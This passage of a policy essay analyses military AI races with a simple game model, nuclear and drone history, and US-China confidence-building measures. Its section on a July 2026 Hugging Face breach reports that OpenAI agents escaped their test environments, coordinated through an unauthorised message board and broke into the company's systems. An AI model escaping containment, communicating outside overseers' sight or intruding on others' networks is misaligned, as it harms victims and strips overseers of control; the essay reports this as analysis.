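Weaker evidence moves p part of the way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the size of the step. It multiplies the odds that the capability is real by how many times likelier the evidence would be if it were real than if it were not. A p of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. A company might release a promotional video almost as readily for a drone that usually fails as for one that works, so the video might be only 1.2 times likelier if the drone works. The video would then raise p to 0.23, and both states would still halt. Evidence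 that is twice as likely if the drone works raises p from 0.2 to a third, the threshold of the prisoner's dilemma. An independent test result that is a hundred times likelier if the drone works raises it from 0.2 to 0.96. A government that starts near a threshold can therefore begin racing on modest evidence.

The choice is different if the rival gets the result and already has a working weapon. The contest to be first is over, but the other state can still try to catch up. If a programme costing 20 would reduce its loss from 100 to 40, building the weapon leaves it at −60 instead of −100, so it is better off building.

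### How long a race lasts

Adding time to the model requires one more invented number, a constant success rate of 0.2 a year for each racing state. If the capability is feasible, this rate gives each state about an 18% chance of success in the first year. With two states racing, the combined rate is 0.4, so the expected wait for the first success is 1/0.4, or 2.5 years. If one state halts, the expected wait is 1/0.2, or 5 years. A state that halts alone therefore delays the capability by 2.5 years on average, but its rival's chance of getting it first rises from 50% to 100%.

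Diplomacy is slow compared with the race. The CCW's parties gave the Group of Governmental Experts two years to develop its text. The chance that at least one state succeeds within that time is 55% if both are racing and 33% if only one is.

At the same rates, a state that joins the race a year late has a 41% chance of being first, because its rival may already have succeeded. Being first is worth 160 more than being second in the model, so the delay lowers the state's expected payoff by about 14.5, or nearly three quarters of the cost of the whole programme. If each state's success rate were only 0.02 a year, the same delay would lower it by about 1.6. A test that reveals how close a weapon is can therefore create more urgency than proof that the weapon is possible in principle.

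### What governments learn from failure

Years without success lower p, because a capability that good engineers keep failing to build is more likely to be infeasible. How far p falls depends on whose failures a government knows about. The table uses the same success rate of 0.2 a year and assumes nobody has succeeded after three years.

| What a government knows after three years | p if it began at 0.3 | p if it began at 0.5 |
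|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it has no programme and its rival is silent | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Only its own failures | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Its own failures and its rival's | 0.11 | 0.23 |

Sharing failures makes the biggest difference in the last column. Two states that each know only their own failures still put p at 0.35, above the one-third threshold, so both keep racing. If they shared their failures, p would be 0.23 and each would rather save its money.

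Secret failures do not reassure a rival, because it cannot tell them from secret successes. But a government may still hide a failure to avoid exposing a weakness, or because it is content to let its rival waste money. Even an honest admission of failure might not convince anyone, since a state close to success would have good reason to claim failure too.

### Fission and the first atomic bombs

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that uranium nuclei had split. Laboratories in several countries repeated the experiment within weeks of publication, so no government had to rely on the German report alone.

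This was a verified result about physics, but it left open whether anyone could make a bomb. In spring 1939, teams in Paris and New York found that a splitting nucleus releases enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible. Leo Szilard, a physicist in the New York group, had asked the Paris team to keep its findings secret, but it published them. By the end of the year, Germany, Britain and the United States had all begun official research. In March 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both by then in Britain, estimated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of the rare isotope uranium-235. Their calculation did more than any experiment to persuade the British government, and a British report based on this work helped persuade the Americans in 1941.

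Secrecy affected each rival differently. Germany's army concluded in 1942 that it could not produce a bomb in time to affect the war, and reduced its effort. The Allies did not know this, and fear of a German bomb drove the American programme for two more years. Late in 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved. By then the Americans were confident of success and also at war with Japan, so they carried on. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project because the German threat had gone. In 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on fission. He wrote to Stalin that the silence meant the Americans were working on a bomb.

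The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. The destruction of Hiroshima three weeks later proved to every government that such a weapon worked. The Soviet Union already had a small programme and good spies, but Stalin made the bomb a national priority only after Hiroshima, when he put his security chief Lavrenty Beria in charge. The Americans also published an official history that August, revealing which methods had worked.

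The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. An American aircraft over the northern Pacific collected radioactive dust from the explosion, a panel of scientists confirmed the finding, and President Truman told the public on 23 September.

Truman then had to decide whether to pursue a hydrogen bomb, which nobody knew how to build. In October a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised against an all-out effort. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed asking other countries to pledge not to develop it, and argued that the United States could probably detect a foreign test. Truman rejected the advice in January 1950. A year later Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked workable, and Oppenheimer dropped his opposition. He told a hearing in 1954 that the new design was "technically so sweet" that nobody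 could argue with it. His change of mind is an example of the shift from asking whether to build a weapon to asking when, though Truman had decided before the design existed.

### AI pilots and the drones in Ukraine

In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a public contest under its own rules in which an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. But the program always had its opponent's exact position, which a pilot in real combat does not.

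In the next trials, AI software flew a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A. It first flew the jet in December 2022, and in September 2023 it fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots aboard the X-62A. The US Air Force announced the dogfights in April 2024 without saying which side had won. A foreign government could conclude that the software could fly close to another jet without crashing, but not how well it fought, because the Air Force was both tester and customer and did not release the scores.

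China was working on AI pilots before those flights. Its state media reported in 2021 that military pilots were losing to an AI opponent in simulators, and in 2023 Chinese engineers described a real dogfight in which a small AI-controlled drone beat one flown by a person on the ground. In March 2023, six months before the mock dogfights, the US Air Force was already planning for about 1,000 uncrewed aircraft to accompany its fighters, and the first two types flew in 2025. That year the Swedish manufacturer Saab also tested an AI pilot in one of its Gripen fighters, and China showed large uncrewed combat aircraft at a parade in Beijing. The trials probably made all these programmes easier to fund, but there is little sign that the trials started any of them.

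In Ukraine, armies test military AI in combat. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that software guiding a drone in the last part of its flight could raise its chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to 70–80%. A pilot chooses the target, and the software follows it if jamming cuts the link. Nobody outside the war has checked these percentages, but each army can check whether the software improves accuracy because the other side's drones keep landing on its territory.

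Captured equipment can also mislead. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that the V2U, a Russian drone carrying a commercial Nvidia computer, could find and select targets by itself. The computer shows what the designers were aiming for, but only test records or a long series of attacks could establish how often the drone picks a tank instead of a tractor. Public evidence that software can follow a target chosen by a person is strong, while evidence that it can choose well on its own is still weak. Russia and Ukraine are both losing soldiers now, so neither army is waiting for better evidence.

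### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

The most widely discussed demonstration of 2026 was unintended. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was until OpenAI took responsibility five days later. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI later explained that a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

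The evidence that AI agents can break into a real company's network without a person directing them is unusually good, because it came from both the victim and the company whose models carried out the attack. The victim used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI admitted its models' role, though doing so was embarrassing. It also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its account of what the models had done, and asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour, as OpenAI (2026) reported on 29 July. An outsider therefore doesn't need to trust any one of these organisations to accept the finding.

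The breach is weaker evidence of a usable weapon. Hugging Face is not a military network, and it caught and contained the attack. OpenAI had also lost control of its agents, a risk that a commander would be unlikely to take in an operation against a nuclear-armed rival.

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, soon warned about American models. In September he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to Martin (2026), *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. He did not allege that anyone had used them against China. The breach was probably only one of his reasons for the warning. Programmers in California had also used AI to build a worm, or self-spreading program, that could have compromised millions of accounts on the Chinese app WeChat, according to Gulf News' *AI 'warning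 shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*.

Fear of these capabilities pushed China and the United States toward both cooperation and competition. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the news agency AFP that the two countries were developing a shared understanding of the risks and felt more urgency to work together. When asked about a coordinated slowdown, Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow agreement between the two countries on AI incidents in late September, but neither country announced any halt.

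Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council on 23 September that his company had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because comparable American tools had more restrictions, The Indian Express reports. A government that heard this could reasonably conclude that it needs a capable model of its own, or at least one that a foreign company cannot refuse to run in an emergency.

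### Weaknesses in cryptography

Armed forces and governments rely on encryption to keep orders secret and to prove who sent them. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not make clear whether they had both found the same flaws.

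American officials had sounded alarmed, then less so. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information. In a separate statement, the NSA and two other bodies said that advances in AI did not pose an immediate and widespread threat, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Both statements could be true if the weaknesses were real but hard to exploit, but outsiders could not judge whether that was the case. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", but that he could not give all the details, The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* reports.

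A rival government can still learn a lot from how the people who know the details behave. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to take several years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Few companies would take on so much work to support a bluff. Rivals can also learn roughly where to look from the statement, because it places the weaknesses in the underlying mathematics and excludes the American post-quantum standards. A Chinese codebreaker who had thought such a search hopeless would now have good reason to start one.

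Chinese researchers had already started a related search. China opened a competition for new encryption standards in February 2025 and published 119 proposals in September 2026 for anyone to attack. Researchers at a Finnish and a Chinese university then collected 556 security findings in two months, of which 63 involved Chinese AI models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). They rated 25 of the 63 as critical and credited a model from the startup Z.AI with helping in 56. These results show that a rival was using AI for this work before it knew the American labs had succeeded. They are not evidence that China can match the American discoveries, because the proposals are experimental and do not yet protect anything important.

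*Chinese cybersecurity expert*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, drew the conclusion one would expect from the model. It argued that China needs its own top-tier models because, if only a few foreign models can find such flaws, foreigners decide when China can repair its systems. Chen Libo, the engineer interviewed in the article, said that Chinese models still lagged in finding bugs in mature, widely used software.

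The American government may have sought a halt of its own. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appear to be continuing. They said that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, much the same argument Cameron Stanley of the Pentagon made against unilateral disarmament.

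Unlike a drone, a cryptographic attack loses most of its value if defenders learn of the weakness and replace the affected system, which favours restraint. In the model, a state has no reason to race against a halting rival if being first is worth less than the programme's cost of 20, even when p is 1. A quick repair could reduce the value below that, but it would not protect messages that intelligence agencies have already copied and stored in the hope of reading them later.

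### How far AI could advance during the Geneva talks

The Group of Governmental Experts has until late 2028 to finish its text. Estimates of how quickly AI is improving give some idea of how many new results governments may have to take into account before then. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the best-known measure, METR's "time horizon", as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. The best models' horizon was then around 50 minutes and had been doubling about every seven months.

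*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) estimates that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow roughly a hundredfold during the Group's two-year mandate, compared with about elevenfold at the older rate. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks. A hundredfold increase would bring that to about 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time work for one person.

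This extrapolation applies to software tasks and holds only if the trend continues. Measurements at the upper end are also imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) describes an estimate for one model that ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

Ordinary work is also messier than a test with checkable answers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter task lengths than METR's trend implies, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports his claim that task lengths are shorter. In October its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their time horizon on that work was only a few hours. But the length of task they could complete at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. They completed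 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March.

Trends in AI software ability apply most directly to cyber operations and least to weapons limited by hardware. A model that can write a year's worth of code won't give a small drone a better camera or a longer-lasting battery. For cyber weapons, a government should be wary of restraint that depends on doubt about whether they work. At the rate METR reports, the length of the tasks models can complete grows tenfold in a year, so if this year's model fails to break into a network in a test, that is poor evidence that next year's will fail too.

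### Races without proof and proof that favours restraint

In many of these cases, the rivals were racing before anyone had proof that the capability worked. Germany, Britain and the United States began nuclear research when a bomb was only a possibility, and the US Air Force planned a fleet of uncrewed aircraft before its AI had fought a mock dogfight. This is consistent with the model, in which racing is the better choice once p is above a third. A verified result is more likely to expand a race than to start one. It often turns a small programme into a large one, as Hiroshima did in the Soviet Union, and removes the argument for stopping.

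Also, these cases are famous because the weapons worked, and historians write less about the ideas that governments dropped or never tried. A call for a halt can benefit from doubt about whether a capability works only while that doubt remains, and it is already gone for target-following drones and automated hacking. A better candidate might be AI that can reliably track missile submarines across the open ocean, which nobody has publicly shown to work. Success would threaten the weapons that nuclear powers count on to survive a first strike. But ministers are hard to interest in a danger that their own advisers consider unlikely.

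Tests can also show that a weapon doesn't work well. In 1985 the Pentagon cancelled the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun with a computer that ranked targets for its crew, after it performed poorly in trials. The army still wanted mobile air defence and bought other systems. Proof that a weapon is dangerous has sometimes had wider effects. An American hydrogen bomb test in March 1954 was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A month later Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a standstill in nuclear testing. The nuclear powers stopped testing from 1958 to 1961, and in 1963 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, though they kept their bombs and went on testing underground.

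In the model, expected losses from accidents work like a penalty. At p = 1, a state that expects to lose more than 40 from accidents in its own programme would prefer to halt if its rival does, and above 60 it would halt whatever its rival does. No outside power has to impose the penalty, but the government has to believe that the accidents will happen to it. The Hugging Face breach might have been evidence of that risk, because the agents' own developer lost control of them. So far both governments seem to have learned at least as much about the agents' power as about their unreliability.

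Agreements also depend on test results that both sides accept. Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", The Indian Express reports. He was arguing against global rules, but his point supports letting governments see each other's evidence equally well. OpenAI moved toward this kind of openness in November by publishing internal figures on how well its models predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this concern. An armed force would find such openness harder, because a test report that could convince a rival that a weapon needs limits would also convince it that the weapon works.

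## Confidence-building measures between rival militaries

Rival militaries can lower the risk of misjudgment by sharing information that doesn't reveal how well their weapons work. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures. For example, if a navy announces where it will test armed drone boats next week, a foreign captain is less likely to mistake the test for an attack, and the announcement reveals little about how accurate the boats' weapons are. These measures leave each side free to keep, improve and add to its weapons.

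Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes confidence-building measures as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. She puts the current American and Chinese plans for AI talks in this category because the plans would not restrain either country's work on AI or change the balance between the two.

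An arms limit might cap a navy at 100 armed drone boats, and verifying compliance would mean counting them. A confidence-building measure might be a promise to keep the boats a kilometre away from the other side's ships. The promise restricts how a navy uses its boats, but not how many it has or what they can do. States can make such promises legally binding, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972.

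### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and their captains sometimes tried to force each other out of the way. In May 1967 Soviet destroyers scraped the American destroyer Walker twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past the carrier Essex and crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. Neither government wanted a battle, but a captain who saw guns swing towards his ship had little time to decide whether the other crew was bluffing.

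The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Ships watching the other side's vessels must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews may not aim guns or missile launchers at passing ships or shine searchlights at their bridges, and pilots may not simulate attacks on them. Each side broadcasts a warning, normally three to five days ahead, of activities on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft. After a collision, the two navies exchange information through their attachés, and delegations meet every year to review complaints.

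The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement made ordinary naval behaviour easier to interpret. Before then, a gun pointed at a ship nearly always meant harassment, but the captain could not be sure. Once crews stopped aiming guns to harass each other, captains faced fewer false alarms. The agreement's annual meetings also helped, because naval officers could complain in private and the other side could discipline a reckless captain without publicly backing down.

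John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1983 that incidents between American and Soviet naval forces were far less frequent than in the 1960s. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement probably deserves some of the credit, although relations between the two governments had also improved in the early 1970s. The agreement covered only the high seas, and in February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. It also did not limit either fleet, and the Soviet navy kept growing for years after the signing.

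### From ships to AI

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, and Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official who disputes that military AI is an arms race, used the 1972 agreement as a model in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Most later lists of confidence-building measures for military AI start from their paper. They suggested talks between officers and between outside experts, more openness about how armed forces test their systems, and an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for uncrewed vehicles. States could also mark autonomous vehicles so that others recognise them, or keep them out of some areas.

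Two of their proposals were to keep nuclear launch decisions under strict human control and to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles. The second is really an arms limit, because Russia would have to give up Poseidon, a nuclear-armed uncrewed torpedo it has been developing.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which advises governments, then reorganized the list by the risks the measures were meant to reduce. In *AI and International Security* (2023), UNIDIR researcher Ioana Puscas separates failures of the technology, such as software that misreads unfamiliar data, from dangers to relations between states, which she groups as miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. Sorting the risks is useful because most measures help with only one or two of them. A hotline can correct a miscalculation, but it won't stop targeting software from spreading to an armed group. In 2024,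 UNIDIR studied how a wider group of states, not just the great powers, might agree on such measures.

### Warnings and hotlines

States can notify each other before doing something that others could misread. Since 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. An equivalent for AI might be advance notice of an exercise in which hundreds of drones fly together autonomously. The notice would give the time and place but not the software's capabilities.

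Notification fails if the warning does not reach the people on watch. In January 1995 Russian radar crews saw a rocket rising off Norway and thought it might be an American missile fired from a submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. The rocket carried scientific instruments, and Norway had notified the Russian government weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews. If software sorts the radar signals, someone has to enter the notice into it as well.

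Hotlines are meant for unplanned events. The American and Soviet governments set up theirs, a teleprinter link, in 1963, after messages between Washington and Moscow had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty in what Israel said was a mistake, and American carriers launched aircraft towards the ship. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why the aircraft were in the air, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war.

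Autonomous weapons could leave too little time for governments to use a hotline. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes a scenario both governments want to avoid, in which one side's AI system reacts to a provocation, the other side's system responds, and the exchange escalates faster than people can intervene. A telephone call cannot interrupt an exchange that lasts ten seconds, but it might stop the two governments from ordering a second round.

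### Reporting an accident

Incident reporting obliges or encourages a state to tell a rival when something has gone wrong. A 1971 US-Soviet agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of an accident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. An AI incident is much harder to define than such an accident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether it would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash.

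A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how a report can change the victim's estimate of whether it was attacked. Suppose an AI agent from one country shuts down a port's computers in another, and the victim's government thinks an attack and an accident are equally likely. A government whose agent had escaped by accident would call within the hour 90% of the time, while an attacker would call with a false story 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a call lowers the probability of an attack from 50% to 25%, and silence raises it to about 88% because an innocent government would probably have called.

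A channel can therefore make matters worse if innocent governments often fail to use it, which they might do because they don't know what has happened. OpenAI, for example, took five days to accept responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. If a government learns of its companies' accidents so slowly that it would call within the hour only 40% of the time, the victim learns almost nothing from the channel, because a call lowers the probability that the incident was an attack only to 43% and silence raises it to 54%.

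Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably need technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She wants both leaders told quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

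### Doctrine, weapons reviews and agreed conduct

Armed forces can also explain how they intend to use a system. The Pentagon has published its policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, so a Chinese officer can read which kinds of weapon need approval from senior American officials. States could likewise describe how they conduct legal reviews of new weapons. If a navy tells its rival that its drone boats return to port when they lose contact with their operators, a rival captain who sees a silent boat turn around has an innocent explanation for it.

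A navy whose boats return home when jammed has reason to keep that secret, because an enemy that found out would jam them. Exchanges of doctrine are therefore likely to stay general or to cover only peacetime behaviour. A rival also has to decide whether to believe what it is told.

Agreed rules of conduct for autonomous vehicles would be the measure closest to the 1972 agreement. Such rules are needed because uncrewed vehicles are already involved in confrontations. Chinese sailors seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016 and returned it five days later, and a Russian fighter struck an American drone's propeller over the Black Sea in March 2023. Neither incident led to fighting. When Iran shot down a large American drone in 2019, Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard. Incidents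 involving uncrewed vehicles may therefore be less dangerous than collisions between warships, at least when no one is hurt.

The old rules could not simply be copied for autonomous boats, because they rely on captains to judge what distance is safe. Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships in 1972, but the Americans refused. Software needs a specific distance, or at least a rule that engineers can turn into one. Boats running the same program would follow it as consistently on the hundredth day of a patrol as on the first, but they would also all repeat the same error, with no captain to discipline.

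### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, the broadest set of written commitments on military AI, in February 2023. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it. Their commitments, which are not legally binding, include reviewing weapons for legality, training the people who use them, testing systems throughout their working life and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also included human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but the United States left this out of the revised text it issued with its partners in November 2023.

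China and Russia have not endorsed the declaration, which greatly reduces its value for building confidence between rivals. Endorsers such as Japan and the Netherlands were already unlikely to enter a war with the United States by accident. Careful testing can still prevent an American or Dutch weapon from hitting the wrong ship, including a Chinese one, but Chinese officers must trust that the testing was done carefully.

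The United States announced the declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. Each REAIM summit has produced its own non-binding text.

| Text | States endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, revised November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
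| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

The texts became more specific as support fell. The Call to Action mostly invited governments to discuss the subject. At A Coruña, in Spain, states considered about 20 principles, including clear chains of command and sharing information on national oversight where security allows. The 35 states that agreed included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while Russia and China moved fast.

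It is unclear whether Washington still supports the Political Declaration. The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn the American endorsement, though it has no obligation to announce a loss of interest. But it declined to join the A Coruña text, which addresses many of the same issues, and voted against even informal UN exchanges on military AI in 2025. A rival would be unwise to treat the declaration as a reliable description of current American policy. Since 2025 the administration has preferred to deal with China directly.

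### What the United States and China have agreed

The first official talks between the United States and China on AI, held in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The American delegation came to discuss dangers such as a loss of control over advanced systems. According to participants cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side treated these dangers as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as a trap.

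In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newspaper describes this as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the wording Lonergan quotes is much narrower. It does not rule out using AI to sort warnings of an attack, and neither does the General Assembly's 2025 demand.

Trump's officials showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. The American and Chinese trade teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September and agreed to set up a dialogue on AI under the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. They held the dialogue's first session during those trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry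 in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed at once. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" as the seventh of eight results. It separately states that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the dialogue and channel in similar terms but calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. Neither text specifies whether a drone with fairly simple software would count as such technology.

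By 5 December neither government had announced that the incident channel was working or said who would answer it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release. The Taiwanese news site UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next session, but neither government appears to have published an account of it, so it is unclear whether it took place.

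The military memorandum is also unfinished, as far as either side has disclosed. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that a working group met for the first time in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed how to exchange information promptly. The Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement and said talks would continue in the coming months.

Treasury and trade officials from both governments set up the incident channel, while officers and defence officials are negotiating the memorandum. Nothing published about the memorandum mentions AI. If a Chinese drone boat rammed an American destroyer because of a software fault, it is unclear which line a Chinese official should use, because the people who understand the fault might be on one and the people deciding whether to shoot on the other.

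China has also cut military contacts in protest. It suspended its military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, when American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023, but UA.News reports that they made little use of it afterwards. If one side closes a hotline to show displeasure, the two militaries are likely to be without it when they most need it.

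### Testing the Shenzhen pledge

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. VOA reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure it always remains under human control. China's account does not mention military operations.

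The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent giving more than one version of the pledge in a single interview. The broadest was that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

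The differences between versions of the pledge matter in practice. Suppose that at noon an American admiral orders a hundred armed drone boats to keep Chinese warships out of a stretch of sea for two days. That night the boats identify a Chinese destroyer and sink it without anyone choosing the target or confirming the attack. The admiral has kept the narrowest version of the pledge, because a human was involved in launching the operation, but has broken the broadest, because the software decided to sink the destroyer. Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike.

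"Major" is no clearer, and the two governments have not published any definition. If it refers to the size of an operation, it leaves out a single drone that shoots down a patrol aircraft by mistake, although that could start a war as easily as a large attack. If it refers to possible consequences, it might include a ship's automatic gun firing at an apparent incoming missile, and no navy would agree to wait for a person's approval before doing that. A workable definition might instead depend on the target. The two governments could require a person to approve each attack on the other's crewed ships and aircraft, its territory or its command systems, with an exception for shooting down weapons already in flight towards the defender.

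An officer who approves a machine's plan without examining it would comply with every version. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war.

China would have difficulty telling whether the United States had breached an agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI. If American boats attacked a Chinese destroyer, its crew would see the boats approach and then an explosion, whether or not an American officer had pressed a button. Very fast reactions by the boats might suggest that nobody was choosing the targets, but an officer could have approved a list of them in advance. The records would be on American computers. China might learn the truth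 from intercepted communications, a spy or a leak, but in the middle of a crisis it would probably assume the worst. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The pledge might even give a government an excuse for sinking a ship deliberately, since it could blame its software and express regret. To be believed after a real accident, a government would have to do something that a deliberate attacker would avoid, such as recalling all its boats or handing over the records of the attack.

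The Shenzhen understanding is currently closer to a shared statement of principle than to a working confidence-building measure. It could still influence behaviour if each president turned it into an order to his own forces, which military lawyers and officers could then cite when objecting to a plan. A televised remark by Bessent, the Treasury secretary, gives American admirals no instructions, and Chinese admirals have even less to go on.

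### Whether a safer race is worth having

Critics can object that such measures make an arms race safer without slowing it, and Trump has given them good evidence. After the September summit, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Bessent said the Shenzhen understanding had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead.

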